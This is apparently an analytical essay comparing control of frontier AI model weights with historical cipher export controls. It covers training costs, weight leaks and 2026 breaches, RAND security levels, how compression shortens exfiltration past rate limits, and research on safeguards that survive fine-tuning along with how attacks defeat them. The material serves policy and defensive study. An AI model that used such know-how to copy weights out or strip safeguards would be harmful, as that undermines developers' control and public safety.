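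Whether the export controls failed therefore depends on their purpose. They could not keep strong ciphers from rival governments, but senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected to lose access eventually, and the committee concluded that delay was one of the policy's two main aims. Diffie and Landau think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. That seems generous, because for much of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. The years after 1977 are a fairer test. The government lost control of the ideas almost immediately but kept considerable influence over mass-market software until the late 1990s.

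US export controls lost their influence over encryption partly because internet commerce created a demand for security that companies could no longer ignore. Open source software also weakened the licensing system, which had assumed that every product came from an identifiable manufacturer. Volunteers in several countries could add strong encryption to a free operating system, and no single company needed a licence for the result. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports among its members and close trading partners, which made it harder for Washington to keep American companies under stricter rules.

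A government would probably have as little success recalling a published method for training AI. Controls on companies that host or sell models are more like the old export licences for encryption, and could likewise affect most users but not the most determined ones.

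## What it costs to reproduce frontier weights

A published training method, unlike a published cipher, has little use until somebody pays for the computation. The final training run alone costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the most expensive models, and a leading company's total research costs several billion dollars a year.

### A complete GPT in 200 lines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published one of the shortest versions of the method in *microgpt*, a blog post of 12 February 2026. His 200 lines of Python train and run a GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, without any outside software. He writes that "everything else is just efficiency", because the program already contains the whole training cycle.

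The program learns from a list of first names and then makes up new ones. It has 4,192 weights, which a laptop can train in about a minute. Its average error starts at about 3.3, the same as guessing at random among 27 symbols (the letters and a marker for the end of a name), because −ln(1/27) is 3.3. Training lowers the error to about 2.37, as if the program were choosing among eleven equally likely symbols, and the names it makes up look plausible.

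"Just efficiency" includes a great deal of work. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, and engineers have to keep them all busy and recover when some fail. Karpathy's network is also close in design to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Leading American companies keep their later improvements secret, although DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish detailed reports on much newer designs. The public method is therefore enough to train a modern language model, but probably not enough to match the best ones.

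### From operations to dollars

A rule of thumb gives the amount of computation in a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of active weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the error depends on the weights takes about four more.

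Training a model with 500 billion active weights on 33 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or about 10^26. That is a very large run even now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations to train. Karpathy's program needs well under a billion operations, so this run is more than 10^17 times as large.

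Turning operations into money requires the speed of a chip and the price of an hour's use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of it that the training run actually achieves. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14. At 40 per cent utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. With a price of $2 an hour, the sum is:

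```
10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14)  = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600  = about 69 million chip-hours
69 million × $2      = about $140 million
```

A single chip would take almost 8,000 years to complete the training run. A company with 30,000 chips could finish in a little over three months, but the chips would cost $900 million at roughly $30,000 each. The company could use them for something else afterwards, so a run costs much less than the equipment.

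The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Denain and Wu were studying Chinese companies, so they based their estimate on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those figures, 10^26 operations would cost $120 million to $560 million. Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent.

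The rule also works best for pre-training, in which the model reads existing text. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Writing answers one token at a time leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. If a tenth of the 10^26 operations went into reinforcement learning at 5 per cent utilisation, that tenth would cost about $110 million at $2 per chip-hour, nearly as much as the rest. That utilisation is within the range Denain and Wu consider.

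### Estimates for real models

Meta is one of two developers that have published enough to check the rule. It trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, all of them active, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, so each chip did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $62 million.

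DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in late 2024. With 37 billion active weights, this comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company reported using 2.788 million chip-hours and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. News reports often cite this figure as evidence that anyone can now build a leading model for a few million dollars.

But DeepSeek's run was cheap because it was small, using about one-thirtieth of 10^26 operations. Its chips were no faster or cheaper than the ones in the calculation above. At DeepSeek's speed and price, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $170 million. DeepSeek's achievement was using better methods to get a model roughly as good as GPT-4 from so little computation.

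DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million figure left out its earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also left out the cost of owning a data centre, because the company had multiplied its chip-hours by a rental price. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated DeepSeek's total spending on infrastructure at about $1.3 billion. A rival could repeat the run for around $5.6 million if it had access to similar chips and DeepSeek's complete training recipe, which it would otherwise have to find first.

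Estimates for American models usually rest on less information. Epoch AI estimated the cost of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It counted the electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the final run used up. It put the cost of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $40 million. Renting the same chips would have cost about $78 million, and buying them more than $800 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which suggests he was counting more than the final run.

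Epoch AI found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's figures up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which would be around $400 million in 2023 prices. At the old growth rate, costs would have risen eighteenfold by then, so either they have been rising more slowly or companies have revealed too little about their largest runs.

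### Research and failed experiments

All these estimates cover only the run that produced the finished model. Before that run, a company trains many smaller models to see which ideas work, generates artificial training data, and sometimes trains large models that it never releases. Denain and Wu tried to find out what share of computing spending goes to this work. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI and the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, had to publish before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

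| | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals leave out salaries, and the figure for Z.ai covers only the computing it bought from other firms. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most final runs from the number of operations. The figures are also out of date for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, though that spending presumably includes serving customers as well as research.

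"Hundreds of millions of dollars" is therefore about right for the most expensive final training runs and for a year of research computing at a smaller company such as Z.ai. It is too low by a factor of ten or more for a year of research at a leading company.

A rival may not have to repeat all of that research. A company learns from its experiments which designs work at large scale and which waste money, and this knowledge can spread much as ciphers did. Denain and Wu mention several ways it spreads: publications, rumours, close study of a finished model's behaviour, and training on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible can help. But a rival that knows exactly which training run to do still has to do it. Most of a leading company's spending therefore goes on research, the part that rivals can most easily avoid.

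If followers skip much of the research, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model the share falls to about 12 per cent, though this is probably too low because Denain and Wu could not subtract the cost of the research behind it. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

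MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs and Z.ai about $27 million, far less than the $400 million for the most expensive single run. Neither company was at the frontier at the time, and Z.ai's share documents predate the model it compared with Mythos.

Some knowledge about training models is hard to learn second-hand. A team that uses 35 per cent of its chips' computing capacity pays less than half as much for the same run as a team that uses 15 per cent, and the difference depends largely on engineers who have done it before. They can spot a run that is going wrong after a week instead of a month. Companies can hire these engineers from each other, so this advantage is not permanent either, but there are few of them.

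### Data that others may not have

A developer with money and skill also needs suitable data. Much of the text for pre-training comes from the public web. A newcomer can collect it too, but has to work out independently what to discard. The rest of the data is harder to get. Companies buy licences to archives, pay specialists to write and grade answers, and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. They may also learn from their own users' conversations, which a newcomer without users does not have.

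No amount of computation can recover a private collection of conversations or expert ratings. Someone attacking a cipher, by contrast, already has all the necessary information and lacks only the time to work through it. In practice a rival can often use other data to train the same skills, though the quality of that data probably varies a lot. Programming tasks that a computer can mark are fairly easy to make in large numbers, while records of how experts do unusual jobs may exist in only one place.

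### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published a way to measure the difference between an object that is short to describe and one that is quick to produce. He called it logical depth. It applies to any string of digits, and it looks at the programs that could print the string. Some are wasteful, in that a much shorter program could generate them. Bennett left those out and asked how long the fastest of the others takes to run:

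depth of x = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and that cannot itself be compressed by *s* bits or more

The number *s* sets how much waste to tolerate. Without this limit, every string would be shallow, because a program can always contain the whole string and print it.

A string is deep if short programs can produce it but all of them take a very long time to run. A million zeros are shallow because a very short program prints them almost at once. A random 128-bit key is also shallow. No program much shorter than the key can produce it, so a program that simply contains the key is not wastefully long, and it runs instantly. Depth therefore distinguishes a model's weights from a cipher's key, even though both look like meaningless digits.

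The weights are deep only for someone who already has the training data. Thirty-three trillion tokens of text take up more than 100 terabytes, whereas 500 billion weights take up one, so a program that contained all the text and trained the model would be far longer than one that just contained the weights. But Bennett also defined depth relative to information that one already has. Given the text, the weights have a short description, which consists of the training code, its settings and the random starting values. Running that code takes about 10^26 operations.

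Nobody has proved that producing the weights has to take so many computing steps. Bennett's logical depth depends on the fastest suitable program that could exist, and researchers know only the ones they have found so far. The computation needed for training is therefore an upper limit on depth, and that limit has been falling every year as methods improve. Bennett's idea explains how a short public method can have a result that takes a lot of computation to produce, but it doesn't let us predict how long that will remain true.

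### The factors of RSA-896

A recent result in pure mathematics had the same combination of properties. RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of two primes. According to Scientific American, it belongs to a series of challenges that RSA Security started in 1991, with cash prizes for anyone who could find the factors. Nobody published the factors of RSA-896 for more than twenty years.

In *RSA-896*, Stephen Weis (2026) reports that he factored the number of that name on 19 September 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. He did not need a new mathematical method. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics chips, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 chip-years. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, adds that he used up to 2,048 chips at a time.

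Earlier that month, Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, had done a slightly smaller calculation, factoring the 862-bit RSA-260. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, reports that Lu's calculation took about 4,900 chip-days and that he valued it at $414,000. At the same rate, Weis's calculation would have cost about $900,000. At the $2 an hour used for the training run, it would have cost a little over $500,000.

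Finding the two 135-digit factors cost several hundred thousand dollars. Weis's web page now lists them, so anyone can copy them for free in seconds and check them with a single multiplication.

The method made a huge difference to the cost of factoring RSA-260. Lu used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for numbers this large, and careful programming cut the cost of its longest stage to about a tenth of what it had been. Before learning this, Scientific American supposed that he had tried randomly chosen primes until one divided the number exactly. He would never have finished that way, because there are more than 10^127 primes of about the right size. So the depth of a number can turn out to be much less than it seemed.

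Measured in chip-years, other calculations can be put on the same scale:

| Calculation | Approximate chip-years |
|---|---|
| Factoring RSA-896 | 30 |
| Factoring a 1,024-bit number | 900 |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 7,900 |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit number | 1,000,000,000,000 |

*Is RSA broken?* extrapolated the figures for 1,024 and 2,048 bits, and chips differ in speed, so the table is only a rough guide. But it shows that frontier weights are much easier to reproduce than the modern RSA keys that protect internet traffic are to break. No one can break a 2,048-bit key using known methods on ordinary computers, however much they spend. A large technology company or a determined major power can afford a frontier training run, though individuals, most companies and many governments cannot.

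### Different numbers that work as well

Reproducing an AI model differs from factoring RSA-896 in one important way: a rival can use any weights that do the job, not just the original ones. RSA-896 has exactly one pair of prime factors, and a pair that is almost right is useless.

The toy model that separates English from Italian number words has many equivalent sets of weights. Doubling all 26 weights changes no label, because the label depends only on whether a word's total is above zero. Large networks have far more equivalent sets. The units within a layer can be reordered without changing the network's answers, as long as each unit keeps its connections. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Two files can therefore differ in almost every position and still contain the same model.

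It is hard to reproduce a model's exact weights by retraining it. The thousands of chips used in training do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order slightly affects how the result is rounded. These differences grow over months of training, so even the original developer, using the same code and data, would probably end up with different weights. The new model would be about as good as the old one, but it would answer some questions differently.

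So the cost of computing one particular file is the wrong measure of how well protected a model is. What matters is the cheapest way to get something that works equally well, including ways that look nothing like the original run. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes one such case. SWE-2 is a programming model that the company made by further training Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cognition did not have to pay for Kimi K3's original training. It compared the result with Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, on four programming tests:

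| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

On the first three tests, SWE-2 beats Fable 5.1 or comes within a point of it, with entirely different weights. Cognition also says SWE-2 is 64 per cent cheaper to run on FrontierCode, the company's own test. A customer with similar programming work might reasonably treat the two models as interchangeable. But SWE-2 scores less than half as much as Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4. Whether a rival has reproduced a model therefore depends on which of its abilities matter. A government worried about one dangerous skill can learn little from an average score on programming tests about whether a rival's model has it.

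## What changes when weights leak or are released

Copying a frontier model is the cheapest way to get one that works as well. The high cost of training therefore limits who can have the model only while its owner keeps the weights secret. Once a copy gets out, the next person to obtain it pays only for the download and storage.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A line that carries a billion bits per second, which many households can now buy, moves it in a little over two hours:

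```
8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds = about 2.2 hours
```

The training run of 10^26 operations in the earlier estimate used 30,000 chips for three months and cost about $140 million. Copying the resulting weights takes about a thousandth of the time and costs almost nothing. A thief may not need a network, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized disk.

Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model on which Cognition built SWE-2, is a real example of about this size. Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion weights in about four bits each. AMD (2026), in *Day 0 Kimi-K3 Inference Deployment*, puts the files at 1.56 terabytes, which would take three and a half hours to transfer on the same line.

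### Leaks and withdrawals

Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights on request to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reported that about a week later, a user called llamanon posted two of the models on the message board 4chan. The user shared them as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another. Meta had trained the largest model for about three weeks on 2,048 chips. At two bytes per weight, that model's weights take up 130 gigabytes, which can be downloaded in about 17 minutes over a gigabit connection.

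Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but a torrent has no single host to take down. Volunteers soon had smaller versions of the model running on a MacBook. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) concluded that safety plans should assume that weights will eventually become generally accessible. In July 2023, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

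The French company Mistral reacted more calmly when one of its models leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user had posted a 70-billion-weight model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's hosted models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify the source of a leak. Mensch suggested on the download page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal. Meanwhile, users converted the compressed file back to a standard format so they could modify it, and merged it with other models.

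In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. They promised to release it again after the test, but months later they still had not. By then other people had put their own copies on Hugging Face, and commercial services were running the model for paying customers. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had little legal ground to object.

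Runway, a company that makes video and image tools, deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason. The model was almost two years old, and many programs depended on it. Those that downloaded it from Runway's page stopped working until someone pointed them to a copy. Hugging Face soon hosted a replacement page under another account, and the deletion made hardly any difference to who could use the model.

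All four developers had already allowed the weights onto computers they did not control. Meta and Mistral had given them to selected outsiders, and Microsoft and Runway had published them. Over the same year and a half, OpenAI served GPT-4 to millions of people without its weights appearing online. The cases are strong evidence that developers cannot recall weights, but much weaker evidence that weights always become public.

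### Break-ins in 2026

More recent incidents involved intruders rather than careless recipients. In October 2026, hackers twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. The first time, they used the company's internal credentials. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, Fireworks began notifying customers on 7 October and at first had detected no access to their models or datasets. A month later it corrected this. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. The second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider.

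"Incomplete models" could mean copies that lack some of a network's layers, which are close to useless, or copies from partway through training, which run but perform less well than the finished model. The thieves may not have cared much which kind they had. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes them as a well-known criminal group that was after money, and 林 connects the attack with a trade in stolen access to hosted models, in which the victim pays for the computing.

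Six months earlier, outsiders had got into Anthropic's Mythos, reportedly by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). "Leaked" is confusing here because people who get into a hosted model can use it until the provider notices and shuts them out, but getting in does not give them its weights.

Neither incident is a known theft of a leading model's finished weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because Fireworks needed a month to find out what its intruders had accessed, and an intelligence service that had copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret.

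### How well companies guard weights

RAND, an American research institute, studied the problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers listed 38 ways of attacking, which range from bribing employees to tampering with equipment before delivery. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that it should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
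|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

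Successfully stealing a model from a company with level 3 security costs more than $1 million, and $1 million is less than 1 per cent of the cost of the $140 million training run. An attacker who can afford a level 4 operation can in effect get that company's model for less than a tenth of what it cost to train.

RAND thought in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The companies' own documents promised less than level 5. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but its policy excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly RAND's level 3 without full protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale, recommending level 2 for models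 that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 only for models that could fully automate AI research.

Security at level 3 does not rule out theft by the strongest attackers, but they also have the least need to steal. A major power can pay for its own frontier training run if it can get the chips, while a criminal gang can't. Level 3 therefore keeps the full cost gap in place against the attackers for whom it matters most. This protection fails if a state steals the weights and then publishes them or passes them on.

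The size of the file gives defenders an advantage that the film industry never had with its 16-byte key. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the computers that hold its weights. At a limit of one million bits per second, a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each would take 93 days to copy out, and someone may notice the theft in that time. A thief who could first compress the weights to 1.7 bits each, as one company has done with Kimi K3, would need only about 20 days. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a disk.

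### Running a copy

Someone with a copy of the weights still needs a computer that can run them. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, because most of its layers contain 896 groups of weights, called experts, and use 16 of them at a time. But the next token may need a different 16, so the computer has to keep all the experts in fast memory. The amount of memory this takes determines the minimum size of the machine.

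The chipmaker AMD fitted the model onto one server with eight of its MI355X AI chips. Each chip has 288 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte). The weights take up 191 GiB on each chip and the working notes for a million-token text take up another 14 GiB, leaving about 83 GiB for everything else. AMD checked that this set-up answered a standard set of 1,319 school mathematics problems properly, but made no claims about speed. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips also has enough memory. The full model needs sixteen of Nvidia's slightly older B200 chips.

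Eight H100 chips cost about $240,000, at roughly $30,000 each, and these newer chips probably cost more. Renting such a server should cost tens of dollars an hour, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company, a criminal syndicate or a ministry. Serving many customers at once takes more equipment. Northflank, which rents out computing power, says that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for commercial use and has not published a minimum.

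Compression lowers the requirement further. The usual method is to round every weight to one of a small number of allowed values, so that the file can store it in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values and two bits allow four. Rounding loses information, so engineers keep more bits for the parts of the network where errors do the most damage. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes tools for running models, gives sizes and memory needs for several versions:

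| Version | File size | Average bits per weight | Memory needed | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Same first choice of next token as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 1.6 TB | 3.5 hours | |
| "2-bit" | 861 GB | 2.5 | 880 GB | 1.9 hours | 90% |
| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 1.7 | 610 GB | 1.3 hours | 79% |

Unsloth calls the last column "accuracy", which is misleading because the figure measures how often the compressed model and the full one rank the same token first, not how often they are right. Two models can word a sentence differently and both be correct, but a program that writes thousands of tokens in a row has many chances to go wrong.

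A second measure in the guide, perplexity, suggests a substantial loss. Perplexity comes from the same −ln(p) error that developers use in training. The scores on Unsloth's test text mean that the full model typically gave the right next token a probability of 69 per cent, the 2-bit version 58 per cent and the 1-bit version 39 per cent. Unsloth still finds the smallest version "surprisingly usable". Its *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* compares the models on one prompt, which asks for an animation of a glass aquarium that cracks and bursts. This is a good demonstration, but it is little evidence of how the compressed model would do on long or difficult work, where a dangerous capability would most likely show up.

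The smallest version ran on four B200 chips at 36 tokens per second, faster than most people read. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* describes running a similar file on eight H100s, a type of chip on sale since 2022, and two terabytes of ordinary memory. Unsloth says the model can also run on an Nvidia workstation, or on an Apple desktop connected to a second machine with 128 GB of memory.

In this respect, released weights are more like PGP than the five lines of RSA on a T-shirt. Almost any computer can run a cipher, including the chip in a bank card, but running Kimi K3 well takes a server that only a small fraction of the people who download it will ever have. Getting access to that server is still a smaller obstacle than training the model was, and many cloud companies rent one to anyone with a credit card.

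### A cipher without a key

Released weights are most like a published cipher in that nobody can take them back. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts them with Huawei's telephone equipment, which the United States has spent years and billions of dollars removing from its rural networks. A government can at least locate physical equipment and remove it.

Publishing a good cipher does not weaken it, because each user still has a secret key. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model is the provider's control over access, which does not extend to copies of the weights that others hold. Anthropic made this point in a July 2026 statement, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it gains from doubts about open ones, but the same statement opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous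 capabilities a public good.

More than 230 technology companies and organisations had signed a letter on the other side. Anthropic disputes its claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Cryptographers publish ciphers for a similar reason, and researchers do learn things from open weights that they could not learn through an API. But when somebody finds a flaw in a cipher, its users install the corrected version because they want to be secure. Someone misusing a model does not want to install a version that refuses their requests.

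Weights also become outdated, because a model stays as it was on the day of its release while others overtake it, whereas the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001 still protects much of the internet's traffic. *Kimi K3*, the description Moonshot AI published with the model's weights, puts the model within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model already trailed on some other tests, such as the exam questions of HLE, where it scored 43.5 per cent without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. In general, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by some months.

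Owners of the weights can improve an old model by connecting it to a search engine, letting it think for longer, or training it further for a particular job, as Cognition did to make SWE-2. Even so, SWE-2 stayed far behind Fable 5.1 on the hardest of Cognition's tests. Catching up across the board would probably take a new large training run, and having the old weights doesn't cover the cost of one. Sharma argues that countries that adopt Chinese models therefore depend far more on the next release than on the weights they have already downloaded. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on its companies' most advanced weights, and these could cut off access to the next model without affecting weights already downloaded.

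How much this ageing reduces the risk depends on the kind of danger. A model that is good at finding security bugs becomes less useful to criminals as programmers fix the bugs it can find. Anthropic worries more about biology, where an attacker might work quickly with easily obtained materials, while a defence such as a new vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. A model that could help with such an attack would remain dangerous long after newer models had surpassed it.

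### Safeguards that might survive release

People who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into them. Some researchers have therefore tried to make released weights useless for one harmful purpose while keeping them useful for everything else. Henderson and colleagues proposed that misusing the model should be so expensive that an attacker would rather start from scratch. Having the weights would then no longer save an attacker money on that one harmful use.

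During training, their method repeatedly simulates an attacker adapting the model to the forbidden task, then adjusts the weights so that the attacker makes as little progress as possible. In a small experiment, they largely stopped a language model from learning to identify people's gender from text without harming its ability to identify their professions. Simply training the model to do badly at the forbidden task did not make the attacker's work much harder. The model was tiny by today's standards, and gender identification was a harmless stand-in for a more dangerous task.

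Later attempts on larger models have had mixed results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) retested two methods that had looked strong and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that techniques of this kind were still insufficient. He adds that hosted models share this weakness, since customers who are allowed to fine-tune them can also undo their safeguards. He is right, but a host can inspect the training material and close the account, which a developer cannot do once someone else has a copy of the weights.

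A different approach is to keep harmful knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out texts related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of such training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

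That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about one-twentieth of 1 per cent of the roughly 550 billion used in the original training. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker must train on more text than this, but not that an attack would cost nearly as much as training a new model. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because the relevant biological texts are fairly specialised, whereas a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

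Filters also make mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from the few dangerous texts that slip through. Modular training tries to deal with this by confining the dangerous knowledge to one part of the network. When a text is labelled as dangerous, the training program changes only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Unlabelled texts on the same subject tend to strengthen the same group. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested a version of this on small models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When some texts were mislabelled, the method removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering did. Teaching biology back took seven times as many steps as it did after an older method, which tries to erase knowledge once training is over.

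A single expensive training run could in principle give a developer both a complete model for vetted customers and a version without the reserved weights to publish. In its July statement, Anthropic described its more recent work of this kind with the research company AE Studio as promising. But the published tests of selective masking used models thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3, so the results may not carry over.

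Even a perfect safeguard would protect only the model that contained it. Henderson and colleagues note that malicious users can get around access restrictions by turning to an equally capable model that someone else has released without them. Moonshot or Meta could spend heavily on removing a dangerous skill from its weights and achieve little if a competitor released a model with the same skill a month later.

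## How far distillation closes the gap

A rival can acquire some of a hosted model's abilities without getting its weights, by training another model on its answers. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

### Learning from answers

The student's developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to give those answers.

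The toy model that separates English from Italian number words can serve as a teacher. Suppose an outsider can ask it to label words but cannot see its weights or training words. The outsider asks it to label the English and Italian words for six to ten, then trains a second model, the student, on the replies with the same learning rule, starting from zero. By the seventh round, the student's labels match the teacher's for all ten words. They also match for eight of the ten words for one to five, which were not in the student's training data. But the student's weights are quite different. For example, the letter w counts 2 towards English in the teacher and nothing in the student. The student also reproduces the teacher's mistakes, such as labelling "otto" English.

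For language models, the error measure is the same as in ordinary training, except that the teacher wrote the text. For an answer of T tokens it is:

loss = −[ln q(y₁) + ln q(y₂) + … + ln q(y_T)] ÷ T

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the teacher's tokens, and q is the probability the student assigned to each one, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens.

The original version of distillation used more information. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer:

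loss at one position = −[p(a) ln q(a) + p(b) ln q(b) + …]

The sum covers all the possible tokens, and p is the teacher's probability for each. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" 60 per cent, "cat" 30 and "fox" 10, while the student gives them 40, 40 and 20. The loss is 0.99. A customer who sees only text gets one word, and the loss is 0.92 if that word is "dog" or "cat" and 1.61 if it is "fox". Over many repetitions, these losses also average 0.99. Training on text alone therefore moves the student in the same direction on average, but with more noise, so the student needs more answers to learn as much.

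Hinton and his colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network trained normally made 146 errors on 10,000 test images. When trained on a larger network's probabilities, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. They then trained the small network on examples that included no 3s. After they adjusted one number, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, because the larger network's probabilities had shown how much the other digits looked like a 3.

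Providers of hosted models do not normally reveal enough of these probabilities for the original method to work. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 model, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, however, can compute all its probabilities. Releasing a model's weights therefore makes it a better teacher for distillation and also makes it free to use.

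### Why a cipher doesn't leak this way

A cipher's procedure is published, so nobody needs to learn it from examples. Cryptographers design ciphers so that the outputs look random to anyone without the key and reveal nothing useful about it. An attacker who can have millions of chosen messages encrypted with one Advanced Encryption Standard key still has no practical way to find that key.

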